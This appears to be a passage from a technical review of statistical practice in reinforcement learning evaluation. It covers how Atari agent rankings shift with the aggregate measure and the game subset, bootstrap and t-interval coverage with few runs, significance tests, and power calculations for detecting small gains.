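Some papers measure learning speed by averaging the return over all of training, which gives the area under the learning curve. This choice can also change a ranking. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), which introduces the Wayfarer agent, compares agents on ten difficult Atari games by their returns over the last 10% of training. When the paper uses the area under the curve instead, the model-free agents Rainbow and IQN swap places.

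### Rankings that change with the measure

The ranking of Rainbow and IQN also depends on the formula in older comparisons. In the 2020 DreamerV2 paper, Hafner and colleagues computed four aggregate scores over 55 games in the long Atari setting. Two use the human-normalised scores. The other two, following earlier work, use the human world record for each game instead of a single test gamer's score. One of these also clips every score at 1, so an agent gains nothing by beating the record.

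| Measure | DreamerV2 | DreamerV2 with schedules | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (gamer) | 2.15 | 2.64 | 1.29 | 1.47 |
| Mean (gamer) | 11.33 | 10.45 | 8.85 | 9.12 |
| Mean (record) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Clipped mean (record) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Rainbow beats IQN by both gamer measures and loses by both record measures. (According to the paper's text, IQN wins by every measure except the median, but the paper's table shows Rainbow ahead on the gamer mean too.) "DreamerV2 with schedules" is the same agent as DreamerV2, but two training settings change gradually during the run. This raises the median by 23%, lowers the gamer mean by 8% and leaves the clipped record mean unchanged. Depending on the measure, a researcher who tested this change could accurately report a large gain, a loss or no effect.

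Hafner and colleagues recommend the clipped record mean because it uses all the games without letting a few dominate the result. But Agarwal and colleagues prefer the gamer scale for their main results, because agents usually play for at most 30 minutes per episode while some records took many hours of play. Also, two of the 55 games have no registered record, so Hafner and colleagues filled in plausible values. And in a table with two decimal places, the step from 0.28 to 0.29 is a gain of almost 4%, so the table can't show a gain of 1%.

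Agarwal and colleagues also ranked eight agents in the same long setting by median, IQM, mean and optimality gap. The order changed between median and IQM, and again with the optimality gap. This last change suggested that newer agents had gained on average but seemed to do worse on games where agents are still below the human level. The performance profiles help explain the results for Rainbow and IQN. Rainbow's curve is higher for scores below 2, and IQN's is higher above 2. Any measure that depends mostly on the lower scores will therefore favour Rainbow, and the medians in the table, 1.47 and 1.29, are both below 2.

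### Rankings that change with the games

The choice of games can matter as much as the formula. Castro compared Rainbow with DQN, the much simpler agent that Rainbow builds on, using five runs per game and the IQM. When he repeated the calculation on different subsets of the Atari games, the ranking of the two agents depended heavily on which games he included. Researchers often use a subset to save computing time, and the subsets they choose vary widely.

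In Wayfarer's results, one game out of ten decides which agent has the higher mean. The per-game averages in that paper give DreamerV3 a mean of 0.58 over the ten games and Wayfarer 0.54. More than a third of DreamerV3's total comes from Beam Rider, where it scores more than twice the human reference. Without that game, the means are 0.41 for DreamerV3 and 0.57 for Wayfarer. The medians over all ten games favour Wayfarer, by 0.69 to 0.40.

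An agent can look very strong on a standard list of games and weaker on a slightly longer one. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports a median of 127.5% of human performance over 56 games, but its median was 21 percentage points higher over the 49 games for which all its rivals had published scores. The paper reports the 49-game figure because only those games allow a like-for-like comparison, and it warns that the gap is a reason for caution. Using more tasks does not fully solve the problem. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the top three algorithms could still change order when compared on 15 to 20 different datasets.

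A researcher who needs a small set of games can use Atari-5, which Castro describes. Other researchers selected its five games statistically so that results on them predict the ranking on the full suite. Castro also recommends tuning an algorithm on one set of games and comparing it with other algorithms on a separate set, a practice that has become less common.

Including every game is also a choice, because it gives each game the same weight. Jordan and colleagues write the aggregate score as a weighted sum over tasks and ask who should choose the weights. They cite Balduzzi and others, who found that equal weights had led to misleading claims of superhuman play on Atari. An alternative is to set the weights through a two-player game, in which one player picks algorithms to get a high score and the other picks task weights to keep it low. At the equilibrium, no algorithm can come first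 only because the weights happened to suit it.

The weights can change the result a lot. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) used a related method to rate agents from many Atari papers together with the human reference player. The human ranked 18th with equal weights and 7th with the new ones. But Jordan and colleagues found that weights of this kind made the estimated scores more uncertain, and *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) found that Nash averaging, a method of this type, did a poor job of ranking eight agents on simulated Atari data. Most papers still use equal weights, and an Atari mean measures performance on an average game from a list that someone chose.

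### One number or a table of games

Castro argues that researchers should rely less on aggregate scores and analyse results game by game. The best settings for an algorithm, the effect of changing them, and the right length of training all differ from game to game. An aggregate score also doesn't show why an algorithm works. Castro thinks understanding this matters more than a higher score, because nobody needs an agent that plays Atari slightly better. He suggests looking for patterns in the games that improve, checking whether earlier papers found gains on the same games, and testing whether the gains hold under different settings.

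DreamerV2 did as well as or better than its model-free rivals on most games but badly on Video Pinball. Hafner and colleagues suggest that this is because the ball is a single pixel. DreamerV2's world model learns by reconstructing the screen, so leaving out the ball barely increases its error. If they are right, any world model that learns this way would have the same weakness whenever small objects matter, and an aggregate score could not have revealed it. Results can also differ between whole benchmarks. In the MR.Q experiments, two simplifications slightly improved the average on one set of simulated running tasks but made it much worse on Atari.

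The case for aggregates is mostly statistical. Five runs on one game give a very rough estimate, and with 26 games some will show large gains by luck. A researcher can then pick out a few games where the new algorithm wins and think of a reason for it. Pooling the games averages out much of this noise. On the Control Suite, Agarwal and colleagues found that no algorithm consistently ranked above the others on every task, so an overall comparison needed some kind of aggregate. Castro co-wrote that paper, and in his later argument he still recommends confidence intervals and full distributions of returns.

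An aggregate score is better for judging whether two algorithms differ at all, and a per-game table is better for finding where the difference comes from. When a gain is only a few percent, how to interpret it often depends on which games it comes from. If a paper publishes its per-game scores, a reader can remove the game with the largest gain from both columns and recompute the averages. If the lead disappears, as DreamerV3's did without Beam Rider, it came from that one game.

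## Confidence intervals from three to ten runs

A lead that remains after its best game is removed can still be luck, because another five runs per game would have given different scores. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval around the score. A 95% interval should contain the true score, meaning the score from an unlimited number of runs, in 95% of repeated experiments. A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that actually contain the true score. Experiments have given conflicting results on how good the most popular method's coverage is with ten runs per task, but have consistently shown that three runs are too few.

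### The stratified bootstrap

The standard error of a simple average follows from a short formula, but an aggregate such as the IQM has no equally simple one. Researchers therefore use the bootstrap, which treats the available runs as a stand-in for all the runs that the algorithm could have produced. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified version, which draws new sets of runs separately within each task:

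```
repeat 50,000 times:
    for each task:
        draw N runs at random, with replacement, from its N runs
    compute the aggregate score of all the drawn runs
    store the result
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the stored results
```

Drawing with replacement means that a run can appear several times in one resample and not at all in another. Drawing within each task keeps the mix of tasks the same. Otherwise some resamples would contain more runs of easy games than others, and the interval would reflect differences between games as well as between runs.

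As a one-task example, the five invented returns from the first section (700, 760, 780, 820 and 840) have 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 equally likely resamples. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resample means are 736 and 820. These are the limits of the 95% interval around the average of 780.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried variants of the percentile bootstrap. The basic bootstrap reflects the percentile interval around the original score, which gives 740 to 824 in this example. Another variant corrects for bias and skew. Statisticians usually consider it more accurate, but it worked less well than the plain percentiles with few runs.

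### What the interval leaves out

The procedure keeps the tasks, settings and code fixed, so the interval shows how far the score might move if someone repeated the training. Other sources of uncertainty can be larger.

The choice of tasks is also a source of uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs on the long Atari setting, to estimate how an agent might do on a different set of games. The intervals became much wider, because scores differ more between games than between runs.

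Tuning adds uncertainty that a confidence interval for the final setting leaves out. Suppose a researcher tries many settings with ten runs each and then trains the best one 100 more times. The 100 runs give a narrow interval for that setting, but a repeat of the search might have picked a different one. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a bootstrap that resamples the runs of every setting, picks the best setting in each resample, and measures how much the winning scores vary. This shows the uncertainty from selection, though each winning score still benefits from some luck.

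The interval also applies to only one implementation. Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own versions of DER and another agent, OTR, because no public code was available. Another laboratory's DER could score outside their intervals.

### Bands that are not 95% intervals

Readers often take a shaded band for a 95% interval when it shows one standard deviation or one standard error.

For a single task with roughly bell-shaped scores, the standard 95% interval is the t-interval:

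mean ± t × (standard deviation) / √N

The multiplier t accounts for the rough estimate of the standard deviation that a few runs give. It approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows, but is much larger for a few runs. Some papers use 1.96 anyway. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026), for example, clearly explains the difference between a standard deviation and a confidence interval, but gives the formula with 1.96 for any number of runs. The table shows how often each kind of band would contain the true average if scores followed a bell curve.

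| Runs | Correct multiplier t | ± 1 standard error | ± 1.96 standard errors | ± 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 58% | 81% | 77% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 63% | 88% | 91% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 66% | 92% | 99% |

With five runs, a band of one standard deviation happens to be close to a 95% interval, while a band of one standard error misses the true average more than a third of the time. (*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* equates one standard error from ten runs with a 50% interval, but the correct figure is 66%.)

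For the five invented returns, the t-interval runs from 712 to 848, a width of 136 points. The bootstrap interval from the same data is 84 points wide. That is too narrow, so the smaller width doesn't mean the bootstrap is more precise. The coverage experiments below help explain why.

Agarwal and colleagues compute 95% confidence bands around learning curves separately at each point, so the band has a 5% chance of missing the true average at any given point. The chance that it misses somewhere along the curve is higher.

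### The interval of the difference

A claimed improvement is a difference between two algorithms' scores, but most plots show a separate interval for each algorithm. Readers then check whether the intervals overlap, which can lead them to miss a real difference or infer one that doesn't exist.

Suppose algorithm P has an IQM of 0.60 with an interval from 0.55 to 0.65, and algorithm Q has 0.68 with an interval from 0.63 to 0.73. The intervals overlap between 0.63 and 0.65, but P and Q could be equal only if P's score were too low and Q's too high by a combined 0.08. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of squares, so the interval of the difference has a half-width of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071. The difference is therefore 0.08 with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.15, which excludes zero, so the data favour Q despite the overlap.

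If two scores have the same standard error, their separate 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds 3.92 standard errors. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 2.77 standard errors. Researchers who require non-overlapping intervals will therefore miss many real gains.

The opposite mistake is to check only whether the rival's average lies outside the new algorithm's interval, which treats the rival's score as exact. If the two algorithms are equally good and their scores equally noisy, the rival's average will still fall outside the interval by chance about 17% of the time.

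The bootstrap can directly produce a confidence interval for the difference between two algorithms. Each repetition resamples the runs of both algorithms, computes both aggregate scores and records the difference. Agarwal and colleagues did this for median scores on Atari 100k with five runs per game. The interval for DrQ(ε)'s gain over DER was 0.01 to 0.21, so DrQ(ε) was probably better, but by an amount that could be tiny or very large. The interval for SPR's gain over DrQ was −0.09 to 0.18, so SPR could have been worse. SPR's gain over DER was not statistically significant with five to fifteen runs, but additional runs showed that it was real.

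These intervals are wide compared with a gain of a few percent. In the example of P and Q, a 3% gain on 0.60 would be 0.018, a quarter of the half-width of the interval for the difference. Published intervals can be even wider. MHWA's IQM of 0.884 had an interval from 0.736 to 1.031, about 17% either way.

Agarwal and colleagues sometimes interpret overlap loosely themselves. For example, they point out that the intervals of C51 and DQN, two Atari agents, overlap a lot in the long setting, although C51 was widely considered much better. The overlap shows that five runs per game leave the size of the gain uncertain. Testing whether there is a gain requires the interval of the difference.

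Some papers pair the runs of two algorithms by seed and analyse the differences within pairs. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), every variant of the algorithm used the same 50 seeds. The paper reports the mean of the 50 paired differences, with intervals from 50,000 bootstrap resamples. Pairing narrows the interval only if paired runs tend to do well or badly together. Three of the variants use simple tables instead of neural networks and get identical randomness from the environment, so some correlation is plausible. Agents with large neural networks showed almost no such correlation in experiments by Agarwal and Bjorck, so pairing by seed would barely narrow their intervals.

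### Agarwal's test of coverage

To study how much reported scores depend on luck, Agarwal and colleagues trained five Atari 100k agents (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each of the 26 games. They tested the coverage of the intervals only on DER, which they trained another 100 times per game. They treated the aggregate score over all 200 runs per game as the true score, drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs from the 200, built a 95% interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the true score.

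Percentile intervals had good coverage for both the median and the IQM from about ten runs per game. The IQM's intervals were much narrower than the median's. With three runs, the intervals were too narrow and contained the true score less than 95% of the time. The paper's appendix gives a slightly lower threshold of five to ten runs for the mean, median and IQM.

Intervals for single games had much worse coverage. They needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games coverage was still below 95% with 30. In a table of five-run averages, the 95% bootstrap intervals for individual games are therefore unreliable, even if the interval for the aggregate is acceptable.

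Three runs are too few for a reliable bootstrap interval. With one task, there are 27 equally likely resamples, and one of them contains the lowest run three times. Its probability is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of a 95% interval is the lowest run. By the same logic, the upper end is the highest run. The interval therefore misses the true average if all three runs fall on the same side of it. For symmetric scores, this happens a quarter of the time, so the "95%" interval has 75% coverage.

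Pooling many tasks smooths out this coarseness, but the bootstrap still tends to understate the variance. It measures the spread of the runs around their own average, which is always a little closer to them than the true average is. With N runs per task, the estimated variance is on average (N − 1)/N of the true variance, which is a third too low with three runs and a tenth too low with ten. For a mean over many equally noisy tasks, a 95% interval would cover the true value about 89% of the time with three runs, 92% with five and 94% with ten. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using a higher confidence level with only three runs. By the same calculation, a nominal level of about 98.4% would then give a true coverage of 95%.

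*How Much, Then Where* (2026) is an example of careful reporting from three runs. It compares two ways to train language-model agents on text-based tasks, such as online shopping, with three runs of each method per benchmark. Its bootstrap resamples the runs first and then the test items within each run, so it doesn't treat hundreds of items as independent evidence. The interval for the difference between the methods excludes zero on all three benchmarks. The paper warns that the coverage is only approximate with three runs, and gives more weight to the fact that the new method won all nine comparisons (three runs on each of three benchmarks). If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, all nine would favor the same method about once in 256 attempts.

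### Jordan's test and why it disagrees

Jordan and colleagues came to a much more pessimistic conclusion. They trained eight algorithms on 14 small environments, including Cart-Pole, Mountain Car and several grid worlds. These train quickly enough that they could collect about 334,000 runs for each pair of algorithm and environment and treat the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 sets of runs at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per pair, and computed percentile bootstrap intervals for each set. A set counted as a failure if the interval for any of the eight algorithms missed the true score.

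When all environments had equal weight, the intervals failed more than 5% of the time at small sample sizes. The paper is inconsistent about how many runs make them reliable. The text puts the threshold for uniform weighting above 100 runs, but the caption of the figure with these results puts it at 50 for fully uniform weights and at 100 for a mixed scheme, in which a two-player game sets only the environment weights. The evidence therefore supports a threshold somewhere between 50 and 100 runs. With game-based weights throughout, the caption gives a threshold of ten runs, but those intervals were so wide that they could rarely separate two algorithms. Even with 100 runs, the average width under uniform weights was 0.15, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1.

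Agarwal and colleagues found that ten runs were enough, while Jordan and colleagues found that at least 50 were needed. Much of this difference comes from how they designed their experiments.

Agarwal and colleagues checked one interval at a time, while Jordan and colleagues required eight to be correct together. Eight independent intervals with perfect 95% coverage would all be correct only 66% of the time. To compensate, Jordan and colleagues divided the 5% error rate by 8 × 14 = 112, which gave each interval a nominal level of 99.96%. This correction makes the intervals wider, so it cannot be the reason they failed. But it also makes them depend on the most extreme resamples, about two out of 10,000 at each end, and ten runs contain very little information about such extremes. The intervals failed more often when Jordan and colleagues divided by 8 instead.

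Agarwal and colleagues normalized scores using fixed human and random reference values and focused on the median and IQM. Jordan and colleagues divided each algorithm's score by the other algorithms' average scores, which they also had to estimate from the sample. They then took the mean, which is sensitive to every extreme run.

The mean is hard to estimate when a few runs go very badly. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with DQN on a small task called PuddleWorld, where about 5% of runs score far below the rest. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no bad run. Without one, the average is too high, the runs look consistent, and no amount of resampling can produce a failure that the data don't contain. In this example, four kinds of 95% interval missed the true mean. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals. An interval for the IQM avoids the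 problem only because the IQM ignores such failures.

Some of the algorithms that Jordan and colleagues used pick their learning rate at random for each run, which increases the variation between runs. They also tested on 14 environments instead of 26 games, so luck on one task averaged out less.

Both results can be right for their own settings. For the IQM over 26 Atari games, ten runs per game seem to be enough, although only DER was tested. For a mean over a dozen tasks with occasional failures, an interval from ten runs may be too narrow. Neither experiment included the Control Suite, but its mean returns are more like the second case because some runs never learn the task. Neither result supports trusting an ordinary 95% interval from three runs.

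### Narrow intervals from lucky runs

A narrow interval from a few runs may only mean that the runs happened to agree. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how interval width changes with the number of runs, using a new benchmark in which simulated robots must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost under a limit. They trained each of eight algorithms 20 times on each of eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval averaged about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five.

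On two of the tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three runs had similar scores and the next 17 varied more. A reader who had only the first three runs would have seen nothing wrong with the interval.

Normally distributed scores alone would sometimes produce this effect. With three runs, the estimated standard deviation is less than half its true value 22% of the time. But Tomilin and colleagues report widths averaged over eight algorithms and over both reward and cost, which should remove much of this chance variation. A more likely explanation is that runs occasionally fail, as in PuddleWorld, and the first three included too few failures. Tomilin and colleagues report that agents occasionally failed to learn on the hardest tasks.

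The paper concludes that extra runs add little benefit after five, and uses ten for its main results. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms whose scores differ by a factor of two. With ten runs, though, the half-width of the confidence interval was still about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, too wide to detect a 3% difference on a single task. The paper also doesn't test coverage, which is how often the intervals contain the true value, so the widths show only how precise the results appear.

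### Alternatives to the bootstrap

With few runs, the t-interval is wider than the bootstrap interval and so reflects the uncertainty better, but it assumes roughly bell-shaped scores. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends the bootstrap as the default and the t-interval if a plot of the scores shows that the assumption is reasonable, which three or five runs are too few to show. Jordan and colleagues also tried intervals based on the t-distribution, which were much wider than the bootstrap intervals.

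Some methods, such as the Bernstein interval, make almost no assumptions. In the PuddleWorld example, the Bernstein interval did contain the true mean, but it covered most of the possible range. Detecting the difference between DQN and another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs with this method, but only 30 with the percentile bootstrap.

A permutation test pools the runs of both algorithms, shuffles the labels many times and recomputes the difference each time. If the algorithms are equally good, the labels don't matter, so the real difference should look like a typical shuffled one. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) uses an exact version, which goes through the possible relabellings instead of sampling them, to compare how algorithms rank on measures of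 reliability.

The number of relabellings limits how small this test's p-value can be. With three runs per algorithm on one task, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, even if every run of the new algorithm beats every run of the old one. With five runs per algorithm there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.008. The bootstrap has no such limit. If all three runs of one algorithm beat all three of the other, the difference has the same sign in every bootstrap resample, so its interval always excludes zero. This happens by chance 10% of the time with equally good algorithms, so a 95% bootstrap interval from three runs has a false positive rate of at least 10% on a single task.

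When each run either succeeds or fails, an interval for the success rate is more useful than one for the average return. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. If all 50 runs succeed, the interval for the true success rate is 92.9% to 100%. The same formula gives 49% to 94% for the rewritten DQN that solved MountainCar in eight of ten runs.

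### Tests or intervals

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) argue in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that a claim of improvement needs a statistical test. They compared six tests on simulated scores with bell-shaped, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and on 192 real runs each of SAC and TD3, another model-free algorithm. They measured how often each test found a difference between algorithms with the same true average.

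The bootstrap test, which checks whether the confidence interval of the difference excludes zero, gave far too many false positives with few runs. Colas and colleagues advise against it with fewer than 50 runs, and against the permutation test with fewer than ten. An exact permutation test cannot produce too many false positives when both sets of runs come from the same distribution, so the excess they found at very small sample sizes probably comes from their implementation.

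They recommend Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal standard deviations. It had the lowest false positive rate overall, but the rate still reached about 10% when one algorithm's scores were skewed, even with many runs. They suggest using a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05 when in doubt.

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether. In their view, a test reduces the result to "significant" or "not significant", and readers misinterpret both. They often take a non-significant result as proof of no gain, although SPR's real gain over DER was not significant with fifteen runs. But with enough runs, even a trivial gain becomes significant.

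The two groups disagree less about the mathematics than it seems. *How Many Random Seeds?* explains that a difference is statistically significant when its confidence interval excludes zero, so any such interval can be used as a test. The warning by Colas and colleagues about small bootstrap samples therefore applies to intervals too. Agarwal and colleagues accept this for single tasks and rely on pooling runs over many tasks to address the problem. Colas and colleagues did not test pooled scores.

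A confidence interval gives more information than a p-value. Suppose one new agent scores 3% higher, with an interval for the gain from −2% to +8%, and another scores 30% higher, with an interval from −20% to +80%. Both gains have a p-value of about 0.24, so both are "not significant". But the first experiment rules out a gain larger than 8%, while the second leaves open almost anything from a serious loss to a very large gain.

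A test is more useful when a researcher has to make a decision and wants to limit how often it is wrong. It also makes the problem of multiple comparisons easier to notice. A paper that compares its agent with five others on 20 tasks makes 100 comparisons, and at a threshold of 0.05 about five would be significant by chance even if all the agents were equally good. The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues describe, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so here it would be 0.0005. The same problem affects 100 separate intervals, but it is easier to overlook in a plot.

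## How many runs a small difference needs

Before running an experiment, a researcher can estimate whether it will be large enough to show the expected gain. Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real gain of a given size. It rises with the size of the gain and the number of runs, and it falls as scores vary more from run to run. Researchers in many fields aim for 80%, which means missing one real gain in five. The calculations below assume that scores follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation. In practice, researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from a few runs, which makes their intervals less reliable, so real experiments do somewhat worse than these figures suggest.

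### The sample-size rule

Suppose two algorithms are each trained n times on one task, and each algorithm's scores have a standard deviation of s across runs. Each algorithm's average score has a standard error of s / √n, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s × √(2/n).

Two conditions determine how many runs are enough. To count as significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, the observed difference has to exceed z_a = 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference varies around the true gain d, so if d lay exactly at that threshold, half of all experiments would fall short. For 80% of experiments to succeed, d has to lie another z_b = 0.84 standard errors higher:

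d = (z_a + z_b) × s × √(2/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of runs per algorithm:

n = 2 × (z_a + z_b)² × s² / d²

With the usual values, this is about 16 × (s/d)². Gelman and Carlin (2014) give an equivalent condition in *Beyond Power Calculations*, where power is 80% when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8).

Because the rule divides by the square of the gain, halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.12 takes 11 runs per algorithm, 0.06 takes 44, 0.03 takes 175 and 0.015 takes 698. (For very small samples the rule is slightly optimistic. A t-test would need 12 runs instead of 11.)

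By the same rule, detecting a 30-point gain on the Control Suite, at the average noise levels that Tanaka and Mahmood measured there, would take about 310 runs per algorithm for PPO, 125 for SAC, 90 for TD-MPC2 and 20 for TD-MPC, so five runs are too few for any of the four.

The number of runs needed also grows with the square of the noise, so a more stable algorithm can save more computing time than any statistical method. On Walker Walk, detecting a 30-point gain would take about 2,100 runs per algorithm with the original DrQ-v2, but only a handful with the version that Bjorck and colleagues stabilised.

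### One task with five runs each

Suppose a new algorithm's true mean score on one task is 0.03 higher than the old one's, the standard deviation between runs is 0.10, and a paper reports five runs of each algorithm. The standard error of the difference is 0.10 × √(2/5), or 0.063, about twice the gain. The better algorithm will average lower in about 32% of such experiments. The observed difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.063, or 0.124, in either direction, which happens about 8% of the time.

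The next table shows how this changes with more runs. The last two columns cover only the experiments that reach significance.

| Runs per algorithm | Standard error of the difference | Better algorithm scores lower | Power | Average overstatement of the gain | Wrong algorithm appears better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 | 32% | 8% | 5.0 times | 10% |
| 20 | 0.032 | 17% | 16% | 2.6 times | 1% |
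| 50 | 0.020 | 7% | 32% | 1.7 times | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 2% | 56% | 1.3 times | almost never |
| 175 | 0.011 | 0.3% | 80% | 1.1 times | almost never |

A non-significant result from five runs therefore says almost nothing about whether this gain exists, since 92% of experiments would miss it.

### Errors of size and sign

Significant results from small experiments are misleading too. With five runs, a difference must be at least 0.124 to be significant. If the true gain is 0.03, significant results overstate its size at least fourfold, and fivefold on average, and one in ten favours the worse algorithm.

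Gelman and Carlin call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors. For unbiased, normally distributed estimates, overstatement becomes a problem when power drops below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%.

One example comes from outside machine learning. A 2007 study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely than other parents to have daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research on birth ratios had mostly found differences of around one point. If the true difference was one point, a significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference eightfold on average. Even with thousands of participants, a one-point difference would be tiny compared with the noise.

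*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows the same pattern in comparisons of classifier accuracy. The overstatement grows when the test set is smaller, the models are closer in accuracy, or they agree on fewer test items.

Reinforcement learning papers often report a lead without a statistical test. Researchers are still more likely to write up a new algorithm that came out ahead, and this weaker filter also inflates reported gains. In the five-run example, when the better algorithm leads, its average lead is 0.063, about twice the true gain. If two algorithms are equally good, the leader will be ahead by 0.05 on average. A researcher who tries several ideas and writes up the ones that lead would therefore regularly report gains larger than 0.03, even if none of the ideas worked.

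*How Many Random Seeds?* compares two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah as if they came from different algorithms, though both used the same implementation of DDPG. One set scored significantly higher, with a p-value of 0.031 and a 95% bootstrap interval of 259 to 1,564 points for the difference.

Calculating the likely size of these errors requires a guess at the true gain. Gelman and Carlin recommend basing this guess on evidence from outside the experiment, such as earlier research, because the observed gain is likely to be too large. They also warn that published gains tend to be inflated. For a new component in a reinforcement learning agent, the best guide may be the gains that other researchers found when they retested similar components.

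*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these quantities help neither to design studies nor to interpret results. It recommends testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size instead of whether it differs from zero. This makes sense for benchmarks, where a real gain of 0.001 is too small to matter. But it takes more data, because the observed gain must exceed the minimum by a margin that covers the noise. An experiment that can barely distinguish a gain of 0.03 from zero will often fail to show that the gain exceeds 0.01. Under both approaches, researchers should decide beforehand which gains are plausible or worth having.

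### Averaging over a suite

Now suppose the same two algorithms train five times on each of 26 independent tasks, and on every task the true gain is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.10. The standard error of the average difference is 0.063 / √26, or 0.012. Power rises from 8% to about 68%, and the better algorithm has the lower average less than 1% of the time. Significant results overstate the gain by only about 22% on average.

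Seven runs per task would raise power to 80%. That is 182 runs per algorithm, about the same as the 175 needed for a single task. The suite can detect a small gain mainly because it contains 130 runs rather than five. Each task on its own still has 8% power, so a table of the 26 tasks would show the new algorithm behind on about eight of them, even though it is better on all 26.

These figures hold only if the tasks are equally noisy. Suppose instead that 25 tasks have a standard deviation of 0.10 and one has 1.0. This is realistic for Atari, since the standard deviation of the three StarGunner runs in the *MHWA* results was nearly as large as the human reference score. The noisy task would contribute 80% of the variance of the mean, raising the standard error from 0.012 to 0.027 and reducing power from 68% to 20%. Averaging it with 25 less noisy games reduces its effect, but it can still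 hide a gain that is present in every game.

On some games, scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs score far above or below the rest. Five runs will often miss these rare scores, so the estimated standard deviation is too small and the sample-size rule gives too few runs. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the scores of DER's 100 runs on each Atari 100k game, and for most games the scores did not follow a bell curve. They were heavy-tailed on Bank Heist and Frostbite, lopsided on Kung Fu Master, and had several peaks on Hero. The IQM discards extreme runs, so it usually needs fewer runs than the mean when tails are heavy, but it needs more when scores are bell-shaped.

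A gain may also come from only a few tasks. If a new algorithm gains 0.39 on two games and nothing on the other 24, its average gain is also 0.03, and the power for the mean is the same 68%. But testing each game separately could easily detect the two gains, because each is about six standard errors, far above the 3.1 that a Bonferroni correction for 26 games would require. The IQM could miss the gain completely if both games are among the easiest or hardest for the agent.

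### Raising scores artificially

Agarwal and colleagues measured how many runs a comparison needs on the Atari 100k benchmark. From their 100 runs of SPR, they drew two separate sets of N runs per game and multiplied every score in one set by a fixed factor, so that its true gain over the other was 0%, 10% or 25%. For each pair of sets, they then compared the observed gain with the true one.

Median scores from two sets of 100 runs per game could differ by 20% even with no true difference. Reliably detecting a 25% gain in the median took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% gain took 100. The interquartile mean (IQM) needed fewer runs to detect the same gain.

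By the rule of squares, detecting a gain of 3% would take about eleven times as many runs as detecting a gain of 10%, or more than 1,000 per game for the median. This estimate is rough, because applying the same rule to the result for a 25% gain would give 156 runs for a 10% gain, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found 100 sufficient.

Detecting a gain of 0.03 took only seven runs per game in the idealised suite, but scores on real Atari games often vary much more. The experiment also made the gain easier to detect with the median, because it raised every score on every game by the same percentage. A real improvement usually raises scores on some games and lowers them on others.

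Agarwal and colleagues also tested the common belief that 20 or 30 runs are enough. They estimated that medians on Atari 100k need closer to 50 to 100, which they considered too many for most projects. This is a large part of why they argue for the IQM.

### Estimating the noise with a pilot

The sample-size rule needs a value for s, which researchers usually estimate from a pilot, a small preliminary set of runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* demonstrates this with two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to the actions and one that explores by adding it to the network's weights.

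Five runs of each version gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905 points, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's t-test gave a p-value of 0.1, so the gain of 1,382 points was not significant. A power calculation showed that, if this was the true gain, five runs per version would miss it 51% of the time and ten runs 19%. An experiment with ten runs per version gave averages of 3,690 and 5,323 and a p-value of 0.0037.

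Ten runs were enough here because the gain was 39%. With the same standard deviations, detecting a 3% gain, or 106 points, would take about 1,950 runs per version.

The pilot has two weaknesses. First, the calculation used the observed gain as the target, a practice Gelman and Carlin criticise. The gain was even larger in the second experiment here, but a pilot that overestimates the gain by chance would normally lead a researcher to choose too few runs. A safer target is the smallest gain that would matter.

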